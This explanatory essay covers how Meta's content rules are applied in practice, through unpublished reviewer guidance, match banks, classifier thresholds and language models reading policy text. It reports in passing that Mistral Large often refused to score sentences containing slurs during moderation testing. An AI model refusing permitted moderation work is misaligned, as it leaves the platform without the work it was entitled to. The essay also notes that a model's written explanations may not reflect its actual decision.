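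The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) printed examples that Meta used to train reviewers. Meta marked "Mexican immigrants are trash!" as "Allow" and "Hispanics are as dirty as the ground we walk on" as "Remove". The public rule forbids insulting people as worthless or dirty because of their national origin, but it protects immigrants only from the most severe attacks. Mexican immigrants fit both categories, and the public rule does not make clear which protection applies. Meta chose the weaker one, much as Facebook had for black children in 2017.

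Another pair of examples is harder to reconcile with the public text under any reading. Meta marked "Japanese are all Yakuza" as allowed and "Black people are all drug dealers" as forbidden. Both accuse an entire protected group of crime, and the new rule bans insults that allege "basic criminality."

At least one example was a mistake. Meta had marked "Allow" on a post that used a derogatory word for transgender people about a 17-year-old girl in a photograph. After The Intercept published it, a spokesperson said Meta had meant it as an example of a post to remove. Anyone who had already trained on that page had learned the opposite of what Meta intended. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told The Intercept that drawing these lines "was always a political enterprise". The examples support her view, since reviewers had to learn most of the lines from a document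 that users were never meant to see.

### A public definition and a wider private one

Five months later, the Oversight Board got Meta to describe some of its guidance on the record. The Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) concerns three Instagram posts with symbols that neo-Nazis use but that also have other meanings. One showed a woman with the words "Slavic Army" and a Kolovrat over her face covering. The Kolovrat is a kind of swastika that some neo-pagans also use. Another post contained drawings of the Odal rune and a selective history of it. The rune is a letter from an old European alphabet, and the Nazis adopted it.

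Meta's public policy bans "unclear references" to hateful ideologies and says that these include unclear humour and captionless or positive references. In answer to the Board's questions, Meta disclosed that its internal definition of a reference also covered "incidental depictions" and symbols as such. Just Security's analysis of the decision explains that an incidental depiction could be a symbol that appears by accident. A user who read the public policy carefully would have had little reason to think that a flag in the background of a photograph could get their post removed, even though Meta could reply that "includes" does not mean the list is complete.

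Meta also disclosed that it sorts symbols into three unpublished groups. The first, a very short list of notorious symbols, counts as inherently violating in ordinary review. The second is much larger and also counts as violating in ordinary review. It includes the Kolovrat, although Meta says it allows that symbol in contexts such as political discussion. The third, also very short, contains symbols with common harmless uses, such as the Odal rune, and Meta's specialists judge these. Whoever assigns a symbol to a group therefore decides who will interpret it and how suspiciously. Meta had never systematically audited the first or third group.

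The Kolovrat post shows how much the published wording left open to interpretation. Meta removed the post, which had been on Instagram since 2016, as a reference to white nationalism. A majority of the Board agreed with the removal but thought the post committed a different violation, glorifying white nationalism. A minority found neither violation and objected to automatically linking Slavic pride with white nationalism. The Board members disagreed even though they read carefully and had months to consider one post, while a front-line reviewer would have had a few seconds and the unpublished grouping to go on.

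The Board asked Meta to publish the internal definition, and Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) marks that recommendation as "implementing fully". Users would then know what a reference is, but not which symbols are in which group. Meta has also declined to publish its list of the most seriously banned organisations and ideologies, saying people would use it to evade enforcement.

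By the time of these disclosures, reviewers' decisions had been training classifiers for years, passing their interpretations of the rules on to the software. Willner described the result as a statistical copy of the reviewers. Removals can carry the same label in the training data whether the reviewer followed the public rule, an unpublished definition, a mistaken slide or a half-remembered manual.

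## How do match banks, training labels and thresholds act as rules?

A company can reuse a reviewer's decision in two ways. It can store the post in a match bank and treat every copy the same way, or it can use the post as a training example, so that a classifier learns to score new posts by their resemblance to old ones. A classifier only produces scores, so the company must also pick the threshold at which its software acts, and it can do all of this without editing its community standards.

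### One decision, many copies

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains how a picture gets into one of Meta's match banks. A front-line reviewer first selects it as suitable. For banks that enforce the policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, two reviewers must then agree, which Meta calls a guardrail against mistakes. Software turns the picture into a hash, a string of data that identifies it like a fingerprint, and assigns the hash to a bank for a particular policy or part of one.

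When another picture produces a matching hash, the software takes the action Meta has set for that bank. It may delete the post, cover it with a warning screen, or leave it alone because reviewers have already judged the picture harmless. Meta can apply a bank only to new uploads or also to existing posts.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of the National Police. It showed three officers with batons beating a person on the ground, above the words "Bolillo y Pata" (baton and kick). The post had been up for 16 months and been viewed three times when Meta removed it in January 2022. It matched a picture in a bank for criminal organisations, where a reviewer had put the cartoon by mistake. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, on violence and incitement. Meta later conceded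 that both decisions were wrong.

Other people had posted the same cartoon. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals (98%). Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but Meta had still not removed the cartoon a month later, when the Board took up the case. Meta counted all the removals but barred the Board from publishing the total, so the appeals show only that there were at least 215.

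No reading of the rules supported the removals, and Meta agreed, so they were an error under the test for policymaking by interpretation. But while they continued, Facebook in effect had a rule against one cartoon about police violence. The decision to bank the cartoon outweighed 210 later decisions that it was harmless, because only the banking decision controlled the software.

Meta described its repairs in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2023). Software monitors most banks for spikes in appeals, and staff can move a harmless picture to an "ignore" bank so that it isn't removed again. Meta planned for more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops enforcement against a picture after a few successful appeals until someone reviews it. Meta was already identifying heavily appealed items in some banks within 48 hours. It refused to publish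 error rates for the banks under each policy, arguing that the figures would confuse people without more context.

These repairs work best on clear mistakes. If reviewers had been evenly split on the cartoon, far fewer appeals would have succeeded, and the first reading might have stayed in force without being flagged. The repairs also can't help much when users don't appeal.

Companies can also reuse each other's judgments about content. In 2016, companies including Facebook, Microsoft and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes for terrorist content, according to *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025).

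### Labels in place of definitions

A match bank covers only copies and near-copies, so a company relies on classifiers for new posts. Training adjusts a classifier until its scores roughly reproduce the labels people gave the examples. The rule's wording affects the scores only as far as the labels reflect it, so any distinction missing from the labels is also missing from enforcement.

When Instagram removed a breast cancer picture in October 2020, its classifier's training covered only part of the written rule. The rule banned uncovered female nipples "except in the context of" health-related situations such as breast cancer awareness. The classifier was trained to find nudity but not to recognize the exception.

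In *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook told the Board that it was irrelevant whether software or a person had removed the post, and asked it to look only at the outcome. The Board disagreed, writing that where removal is entirely automated, the policies are "essentially embedded into code". The Board's argument is stronger, because a reviewer who overlooks an exception in one picture may remember it for the next, but an unchanged classifier will give a similar picture about the same score. Facebook found out about the mistake only because the Board selected the case, and it restored the post in December, after the October awareness campaign had ended.

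The user would also have had trouble finding the exception, because Facebook's notice cited Instagram's Community Guidelines, a shorter text that allowed photographs of mastectomy scars but didn't mention breast cancer awareness.

Facebook promised more training data, better image analysis and more human review where the software was less certain. The eventual fix sent 2,500 additional posts to human review in 30 days, or roughly 80 a day. Reviewers may have removed some of them, so the figure doesn't show how many stayed up. But the 30 days ran from 25 February to 27 March 2023, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025), so the count missed October, when people presumably share the most pictures of this kind.

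Labels can also be unevenly distributed across languages. Kayyali suspects that platforms trained their terrorism classifiers on a disproportionate amount of Arabic. According to documents leaked from Facebook in 2020, which Kayyali cites, its algorithms "incorrectly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 percent of the time". The phrase is ambiguous, but it probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts deleted as terrorist content were non-violent. Meta acknowledged internally in October 2023 that it had not been using its Hebrew classifier for hostile speech on Instagram comments, because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly. The published ban on hostile speech applied to both languages, and a user could not have learned from it that enforcement differed.

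### The threshold as a standard of proof

Suppose a classifier's scores are calibrated, which means that of all the posts scoring 0.7, 70% really do break the rule. Let *p* be a post's score, *W* the cost of a wrongful removal and *M* the cost of a miss, that is, of leaving up a post that breaks the rule. If the company removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is *pM*. Removing is cheaper when

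(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*,

which rearranges to *p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*). The best threshold is therefore

*t* = *W*/(*W* + *M*).

In the formula, the threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a miss. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense for a company that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss. A threshold of 0.25 makes sense if a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful removal. Each threshold corresponds to one ratio, so anyone who picks a threshold has implied a ratio, even if they picked it for another reason, such as a shortage of reviewers.

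Courts deal with the same problem through standards of proof. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. That ratio would put the threshold for conviction at a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 0.91.

In an invented example, 1,000 posts have calibrated scores: 100 score 0.9, 200 score 0.6 and 700 score 0.3. On average, 420 break the rule (90, 120 and 210 respectively).

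| Threshold | Posts removed | Removed posts that break no rule | Rule-breaking posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 330 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 580 | 0 |

The text of the rule, the posts and the classifier are the same in every row. When the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.25, all 700 people whose posts scored 0.3 lose those posts, although 490 of these people complied with the rule. Similarly, a speed camera set to trigger at 55 in a 50 zone makes the enforced limit different from the posted one. Unlike drivers, who can check their speed, users can't see their scores.

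Each of the 580 wrongful removals is an error when one looks at it alone. It is harder to call the threshold an error. A company that chooses 0.25 can estimate in advance how many innocent posts it will remove, and it accepts those removals in order to catch more violations. Nobody can correct this by making the software follow the text, because the text doesn't say how sure the enforcer has to be. (A bug is different. One briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025, Meta disclosed, and presumably nobody had chosen those mistakes as the price of anything.)

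Platforms often use more than one threshold. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that send a post to a reviewer at a lower score and remove it automatically only at a very high one. Precision and recall help in judging any threshold. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.25 reduces precision from 90% to 42% and raises recall from 21% to 100%. Kayyali warns that a company that calls its classifier "99% accurate" could mean either measure or something else.

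### October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for four policies, according to the Oversight Board: violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. Meta told the Board that the changes applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages, and that it was putting safety first.

The Board gave no numbers. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (2023) describes managers making Instagram's filters stricter in response to a surge of hateful comments, then making them stricter still for the Palestinian territories alone. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which relays the Journal's reporting, says the threshold was 80% before the war, 40% in the region afterwards, and then 25% for Palestinians.

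If the scores were calibrated, a 40% threshold implies that a miss is one and a half times as bad as a wrongful suppression, and a 25% threshold implies that it is three times as bad. Compared with the usual 80% threshold, the 25% threshold Meta used for Palestinian comments gave a miss twelve times as much weight relative to a wrongful suppression. Users reported that Instagram moved suppressed comments to the bottom of the thread, where people had to click to see them. Hiding a comment harms its author less than deleting it, which justifies a fairly low threshold but doesn't explain why the threshold should differ between neighbouring populations.

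Meta said that more Palestinian comments broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold to get the same results as elsewhere. The formula by itself gives this argument little support. It doesn't include the share of comments that break the rules, because a calibrated score already reflects how likely each comment is to be a violation. If violations were more common, more comments would pass 80% without any change to the threshold.

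There are better arguments for a lower threshold. Perhaps each additional hateful comment does more harm when there are already thousands, which would raise *M*. Or perhaps the classifier scored hostile comments in Palestinian Arabic too low. An earlier audit commissioned by Meta had found that its Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for that dialect, but if they also scored harmless comments too high, a lower threshold would make matters worse. Choosing a threshold also means choosing between two kinds of equal treatment: the same threshold for everyone, or the same amount of visible abuse everywhere. Meta had publicly pledged to apply its policies equally around the world, which could mean either.

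The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* quotes internal messages in which an engineer worried that the change might be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the measure and said it was a necessary response to a spike in hateful content.

Users saw only the results. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) reports that Instagram also hid a comment consisting only of hashtags such as #ceasefirenow. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said that the company hid the flag in certain "offensive" contexts and had created no new policy on flag emojis. The Intercept could not establish why Instagram hid these comments. But a threshold of 25% could lead to such comments being hidden without any policy on flags, because it allows the software to hide a comment that is probably harmless.

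### Two videos from the war

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children, and the caption condemned the attack. Meta's software removed the video as violent and graphic content, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifier indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rule. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, no person reviewed either decision.

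After the Board selected the case, Meta could not determine whether the video showed visible internal organs, which the rule forbids, and called it borderline. It added that the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen even if organs had been visible, because the user was raising awareness. The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the removal, but a post with a high score could have come down under the old threshold too. The automatic appeal is the more serious flaw, because using the same score again can't reveal that the score is wrong.

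In this case the policy's text supported two outcomes. One line banned videos of internal organs outside medical settings, but the policy's rationale allowed graphic content that helps people condemn or raise awareness of human rights abuses. Meta's software apparently couldn't choose a warning screen based on such a caption, so it applied the stricter reading to every video of this kind. Meta also told its human reviewers to follow the letter of the specific bans, so the software's result is hard to dismiss as a malfunction.

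After restoring the post, Meta added the video to a match bank that keeps identical videos up behind a warning screen for adults. The corrected decision was then applied to other copies of the video, just as the mistaken decision about the Colombian cartoon had been applied to other copies of the cartoon.

The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* concerns a Facebook video of a woman pleading with her kidnappers on 7 October. Meta's policy banned footage of the moment of a designated terrorist attack on visible victims, even if users shared it to condemn the attack. The caption made no difference, so a match bank could enforce the rule accurately, and Meta put the video in one. The Board agreed that the removal followed the policy at the time. Meta withheld the usual strikes to soften the effect of these automatic removals.

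Then families of the victims began sharing such videos to draw attention to what had happened. Meta made an exception for posts that condemned the kidnappings, raised awareness, reported news or called for the hostages' release. Two copies of the same video could now need different treatment depending on their captions, which matching alone cannot provide. Meta wasn't sure it had enough reviewers. From about 20 October it applied the exception only to accounts in its cross-check programme, which guarantees extra human review to selected users. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November, for new posts only, and did not announce it until 5 December.

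For nearly four weeks, a cross-checked account could post the video with a caption condemning the attack, but an ordinary user could not. This was ordinary policymaking by the company, although users could not see it, and the number of available reviewers determined who benefited.

As of 11 December, Meta had not restored its thresholds. It later told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when. The choice applied to a whole region for more than two months, so it meets the test's conditions on class and persistence. Whether it meets the authorship condition is less clear, because the public accounts mention "managers" and an "order" but do not show whether the people responsible for the rules approved the thresholds.

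### Higher confidence from January 2025

Zuckerberg announced in January 2025, the same day Meta rewrote its hate speech rule, that the company's filters would require "much higher confidence" before removing content. Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those actions were mistakes, not counting its measures against large spam attacks. It raised thresholds, sometimes required several layers of review, added signals to some classifiers and switched off systems that made too many mistakes. It would rely more on user reports for less severe violations.

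Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) shows that removals fell across a range of policies, as did appeals and restorations. Mistakes in the United States fell by half. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta put the reduction in mistakes at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

A higher threshold can produce numbers like these even if the classifier is no better at telling which posts break the rule. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts wrongful removals by 89%, from 90 to 10, but leaves up another 120 posts that break the rule. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, criticised Meta's first report on these grounds, calling the drop in mistakes a by-product of looking for fewer violations. That is probably only part of the explanation, since Meta says it also improved some classifiers. Its reports don't separate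 the two effects.

Meta has since begun publishing precision, which it estimates from samples of the content it acts on. The first figures, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram. A company could score well on precision by removing only the most obvious violations. These reports don't give recall, which would show how much it misses.

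Meta reports prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content breaking the rules. It said at first that prevalence was largely unchanged for most types of violation. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose much more.

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation of the change |
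|---|---|---|
| Last of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affect how samples are labelled |
| Last of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta gave no figure for the second quarter of 2025, but it said that prevalence had risen again "as a result of changes we made to reduce mistakes". This is the best evidence in the series that the new settings let more forbidden content through, because Meta had a strong incentive to give another explanation. Meta responded in part by revising its enforcement guidance. The numbers are difficult to interpret from the third quarter on. Prevalence has roughly tripled since the end of 2024, but as with nudity on Instagram,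 some of the increase may come from the new labelling rather than from more gore in people's feeds.

An outside count suggests a larger change for hate speech. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). Meta's prevalence figures may not show such an increase even if it is real, because they cover only what the current rules forbid, and Meta narrowed its hate speech rule the same day it announced the higher thresholds. Some of those comments are now allowed, while others still break the rule but score too low for the software to act on them, and users can't tell the two apart.

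## What changes when a language model reads the rule text itself?

In policy-as-prompt moderation, the language model receives the text of the policy along with every post, unlike a classifier, which never receives that text. The platform's software assembles a prompt from the policy, the post and an instruction to decide whether the post breaks the policy. It may add a few examples of posts that do and don't break the policy. The model returns a label, and in some systems also a score or a written explanation.

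A rule is much quicker to change when a language model reads its text. To undo the contractors' reading of "praise" in the invented case of the news report, the platform would have to relabel a few thousand posts and retrain the classifier. With a language model, the policy team could add the sentence "Quoting a group in a news report is not praise", and it would be part of the model's input for the next post.

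If nobody thinks to add that sentence, the model still has to return a label. Its labels then determine what "praise" covers, based on how people used the word in its training text and on any later training by its developer. Similar posts will mostly get the same label as long as the platform keeps the same model and prompt. All four conditions of the test for policymaking by interpretation can therefore hold without anyone having considered the question, whereas the contractors knew they had agreed on an answer.

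A prompt is also more fragile than a set of labels. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* that a labelled dataset contains so many examples that individual mistakes tend to average out. A prompt has no such redundancy, so one badly phrased sentence can affect every decision.

The model also follows instructions other than the platform's rule. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe a stack of prompts in which the model developer's instructions take priority over those of its customers. If the policy of a platform that rents the model conflicts with the developer's instructions, the model is supposed to follow the developer's.

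### Training a model to follow any policy

A general-purpose model already has some concept of hate speech, and it may apply that instead of the policy in the prompt. Dave Willner, who drafted Facebook's first long rulebook, helped build a model meant to prevent this. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on the same posts under contradictory policies. A post containing a mild slight against a minority breaks a hate speech policy that bans microaggressions but complies with one that bans only violent threats against a few listed groups. A model that has only learned what hate speech usually looks like will give the same answer under both policies, so it will get one of them wrong.

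The method needs policies that give clear answers, because otherwise the model could succeed by guessing what people generally find offensive. To get them, the team drafted a policy and had Claude 3 Opus, a language model, reword it without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool running on GPT-4, then labelled the same posts under both versions. Where the labels differed, people decided which was the more faithful reading, and they revised the policy to remove the ambiguity. They repeated this until the two sets of labels reached an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If each version flags 100 posts, a score of 0.9 means that 90 of them are the same posts.)

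The team wrote a moderately strict policy for each of seven subjects, then stricter and looser versions. For some subjects, they also wrote versions that differed only in a definition or a protected group. They used these policies to fine-tune Gemma 2, a fairly small Google model with 9 billion parameters. The resulting model, CoPE, reads a policy and a post and outputs 0 or 1.

The test used posts and policy versions that CoPE had not seen in training. The table gives F1 scores for five of the subjects and for ETHOS, a public hate speech dataset.

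| Content | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 73% |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 84% | 84% | 74% |
| Incivility towards other users | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 64% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 70% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 50% |

CoPE matched or beat a far larger model, which is good evidence that a small model can learn to follow a written policy when the policy gives a clear answer. It is weaker evidence about the rules that cause most of the trouble, because the team deliberately left out criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. Meta's exception for slurs depends on whether the speaker's intention is clear, so a rule like that would have been excluded from the training set.

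People reviewed only the posts on which the two wordings produced different labels. If the GPT-4 tool misread both wordings in the same way, its wrong label was treated as correct, and CoPE learned from it. The team tested CoPE only in English, and the model gives no reasons for its decisions.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also from 2025, does give reasons. A developer supplies a policy and a post, and the model works through the policy in several steps before it returns a label and an explanation. OpenAI built it on gpt-oss, its family of openly downloadable models, so a platform can run it on its own machines. Among the existing systems they surveyed, Chakrabarti and colleagues count only three, including gpt-oss-safeguard, that are designed to take a customer's own policy. Most of the others have fixed categories of harm that can't be changed without retraining. Chakrabarti and colleagues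 left gpt-oss-safeguard out of their published comparison with CoPE.

An explanation would have let a reviewer of the news report case see that the model had treated a quotation as praise. Such an explanation is close to the log Citron wanted automated systems to keep. But a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that most explanations in automated hate speech detection still come after the decision or only point to individual words.

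### Small changes to the prompt

Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, tested how much a policy's presentation matters. Moderators at a large music platform labelled 2,115 typed user requests for playlists. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then sorted requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating", using short descriptions of each. The researchers kept the policy's meaning nearly constant and varied its style. One version used bullet points and sections, one was wordy, one was concise, and one differed from the original in punctuation.

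The version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and the wordy version was the least accurate. The concise and repunctuated versions were almost equally accurate, at 78.97% and 78.90%, a difference well within chance. But they did better on different categories and classified some requests differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Two prompts can each get 21 requests in 100 wrong without getting the same 21 wrong. A company that compares only overall accuracy would consider them interchangeable, even though the choice between them determines whether some people's requests are blocked.

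Converting the policy from plain text into a data format such as JSON changed the model's accuracy. Adding facts and examples to the policy raised accuracy on average, though not equally for every category, so a longer policy seems to help as long as the extra text adds information.

These results come from one small, now old model tested on very short texts, and some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Decisions can also vary for reasons other than the prompt. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which models fine-tuned for moderation changed individual decisions depending on the random seed used in training. But prompts make it newly easy for someone to cause such changes. An engineer who tidies up a prompt's formatting may change which posts come down, and neither the engineer nor the policy team would think of it as editing the rules.

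Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to a prompt and the reason for it. They concede that documenting every changed comma would be a burden. A safeguard that takes less work would be to run the old and new prompts on the same few thousand posts and have someone read the posts whose labels change.

### The same post, judged by another model

Replacing the model can matter more than rewording the prompt. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated about 1.34 million sentences from templates and ran them through seven systems. The 958,500 hateful sentences each combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, and most added a call to exclude or harm the group. The other sentences were positive or neutral.

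The systems included four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API, which scores toxicity. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.943, while Perspective gave them an average of 0.514. Scores for sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.417 (OpenAI's service) to 0.943.

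These averages probably exaggerate the disagreement, because the systems use the scale differently. OpenAI's service seems to flag a sentence above about 0.40, and Mistral's only above 0.629. Different thresholds don't explain the gap on positive sentences as easily. Mistral's service scored compliments about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. Apparently Mistral's service rates praise for a hate group as hateful, while OpenAI's rates the sentence by how friendly it is. Both are possible readings of "hate speech" when the term is undefined.

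Fasching and Lelkes gave the models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see how the models would interpret the term without one. Their results therefore show how models fill a gap in a rule. A detailed policy should bring the answers closer together, but it didn't make older models agree. In the CoPE tests, which used written policies designed to be unambiguous, GPT-4o caught 17% of the harassing posts and Llama 3.1 caught 87%, though Llama also flagged a great many harmless ones.

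Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs, presumably because of safeguards its developer had built in. A platform that had chosen this model to enforce a ban on slurs would have encountered the stack of instructions that Neumann and colleagues describe.

Later work mostly points the same way. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that signs of the speaker's ethnicity can flip a model's decision about whether a text is hateful, and that the share of flips varies by ethnicity. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) tested four models on three datasets, assigning them personality types in the prompt. Both the personality and the choice of model changed the labels. One small model, Ministral 8B, often contradicted the human labels on one dataset at least 70% of the time, which is worse than chance on a yes-or-no question and may reflect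 that model more than the personalities. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, attribute differences between models' hate speech decisions to censorship in the systems companies deploy, rather than to safety training alone.

The models that Fasching and Lelkes compared are now about two years old. Malik and colleagues found larger models more robust, so today's leading models very likely follow a supplied definition better and more consistently. But two excellent models can still differ on questions that the rule text leaves open.

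### Meta's rollout

Meta was already testing language models for content moderation in 2025. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes the company as saying that it was seeing the models perform "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". In March 2026, Meta announced a move to more advanced AI, which also means fewer reviewers from outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirms that the new tools use large language models.

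According to early results in Meta's announcement, the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and they cut user reports of impersonation by over 80% for the most frequently impersonated celebrities. They also found twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta said the systems would work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older systems had covered about 80 languages.

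These numbers are impressive, but they come mostly from subjects where people seldom dispute what the rule means. One of Meta's examples is a fake sporting goods shop that used a real brand's logo, a suspicious web address and very low prices. Detecting such a shop takes skill, but fraud is clearly against the rules.

In June, the Financial Times reported that Meta was shifting content review from people to language models, which already handled about half of human review requests. Outlets that relayed the story disagree about whether the models took over that half in 2025 or 2026. The shift could save billions of dollars a year, though Meta says its aim is quality. People still generally handled users' appeals, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*.

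Meta trained the models on human reviewers' past decisions, including, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), decisions on appeals. Because of this training, the system is not pure policy-as-prompt moderation and, like the older classifiers, can pick up reviewers' habits, including interpretations that no written rule contains. Meta hasn't said in its own posts whether its models receive the public Community Standards, the longer enforcement guidance or some third text.

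The Decoder reports that Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own new model, Muse Spark. If the two models fill gaps in the rules differently, the switch can change what users may post without any change to the Community Standards. Training both models on the same past decisions would reduce the difference. Meta has published no comparison of the two, so outsiders can't tell how many posts, if any, would get a different decision.

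### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta's main evidence for the change is that in its tests, language models made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. If both figures come from the same posts, that is a real improvement, because a higher threshold alone would have reduced the number of violations found.

Meta's posts and press statements do not give the number of posts tested, the languages and policies covered, or the error rates behind the percentages. Meta says that every model must meet "specific accuracy benchmarks" but does not say what they are. It uses experienced reviewers as the benchmark, so we know roughly who sets the standard, but not what happens when those reviewers disagree or when an ambiguous rule makes it unclear what counts as a mistake.

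The averages could also hide worse results in less widely spoken languages. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 in widely spoken languages and 100 in others. If the model cuts the 900 by a fifth, to 720, and increases the 100 by half, to 150, it makes 870 mistakes in total. That is 13% fewer overall, but speakers of the smaller languages would be considerably worse off.

Staff accounts are consistent with that possibility but don't establish it. In June, employees said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that the rollout was too fast for the amount of oversight. Some also complained that Meta had too few measures of performance, which Meta denies, according to heise online. In November, employees described systems that struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and "skeleton teams" with half or two-thirds of their former staff, according to Guardian reporting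 relayed by Harrison Dupré. One tried to reach certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to get help for a user with a complicated case, even for people who know someone at Meta.

These are anonymous accounts from people whose colleagues have lost their jobs, and they contain no error rates. Meta responded by citing two figures from what it called its latest tests. It had given the same figures five months earlier, in June, so either the results had not changed despite rapid progress in AI or the tests were not recent.

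### Deliberation

Neumann and colleagues object to the whole approach, however accurate the models become. They argue that besides applying the text of the rules, moderators discuss hard cases, hear appeals and notice when a community starts using a word differently. A language model learned its words from old text, so it "can only look backward". They conclude that models should assist human decisions rather than replace them.

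The criticism that language models rely on the past applies at least as well to the alternatives. A language model can apply a new sentence in the rules as soon as someone writes it. A classifier is trained only on old labels, and human reviewers have to unlearn the previous version of a rule. In January 2025, some reviewers learned Meta's new version from training material that contained a mistake.

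But someone still has to notice that the rule needs a new sentence. A model that correctly applied Meta's original ban on videos of the 7 October kidnappings would have kept removing the copies that families shared to raise awareness, until people at Meta wrote an exception for them. Once the exception existed, a model that could read the captions might have let Meta apply it to all accounts from the start, instead of first to accounts in its cross-check program.

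The argument about deliberation also assumes that front-line reviewers at large platforms deliberated more than they had time to. They worked in seconds, and Chakrabarti and colleagues write that they are largely not allowed to use discretion. Even Willner's experienced colleagues at Facebook often disagreed. A single model would at least treat identical posts more consistently, and it could cover languages for which a company has few reviewers or labeled examples. It could ease problems such as Meta's shortage of Hebrew training data in 2023, although Neumann and colleagues note that performance still drops outside English.

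Neumann and colleagues' argument is stronger for communities that govern themselves. Volunteer moderators write their own rules and learn from applying them where the wording is unclear. If they hand that work to a model, they lose the experience they need to revise the rules well. They may also start wording rules so that a model can apply them easily. Palla and colleagues similarly worry that companies might come to prefer simple rules because models apply them reliably.

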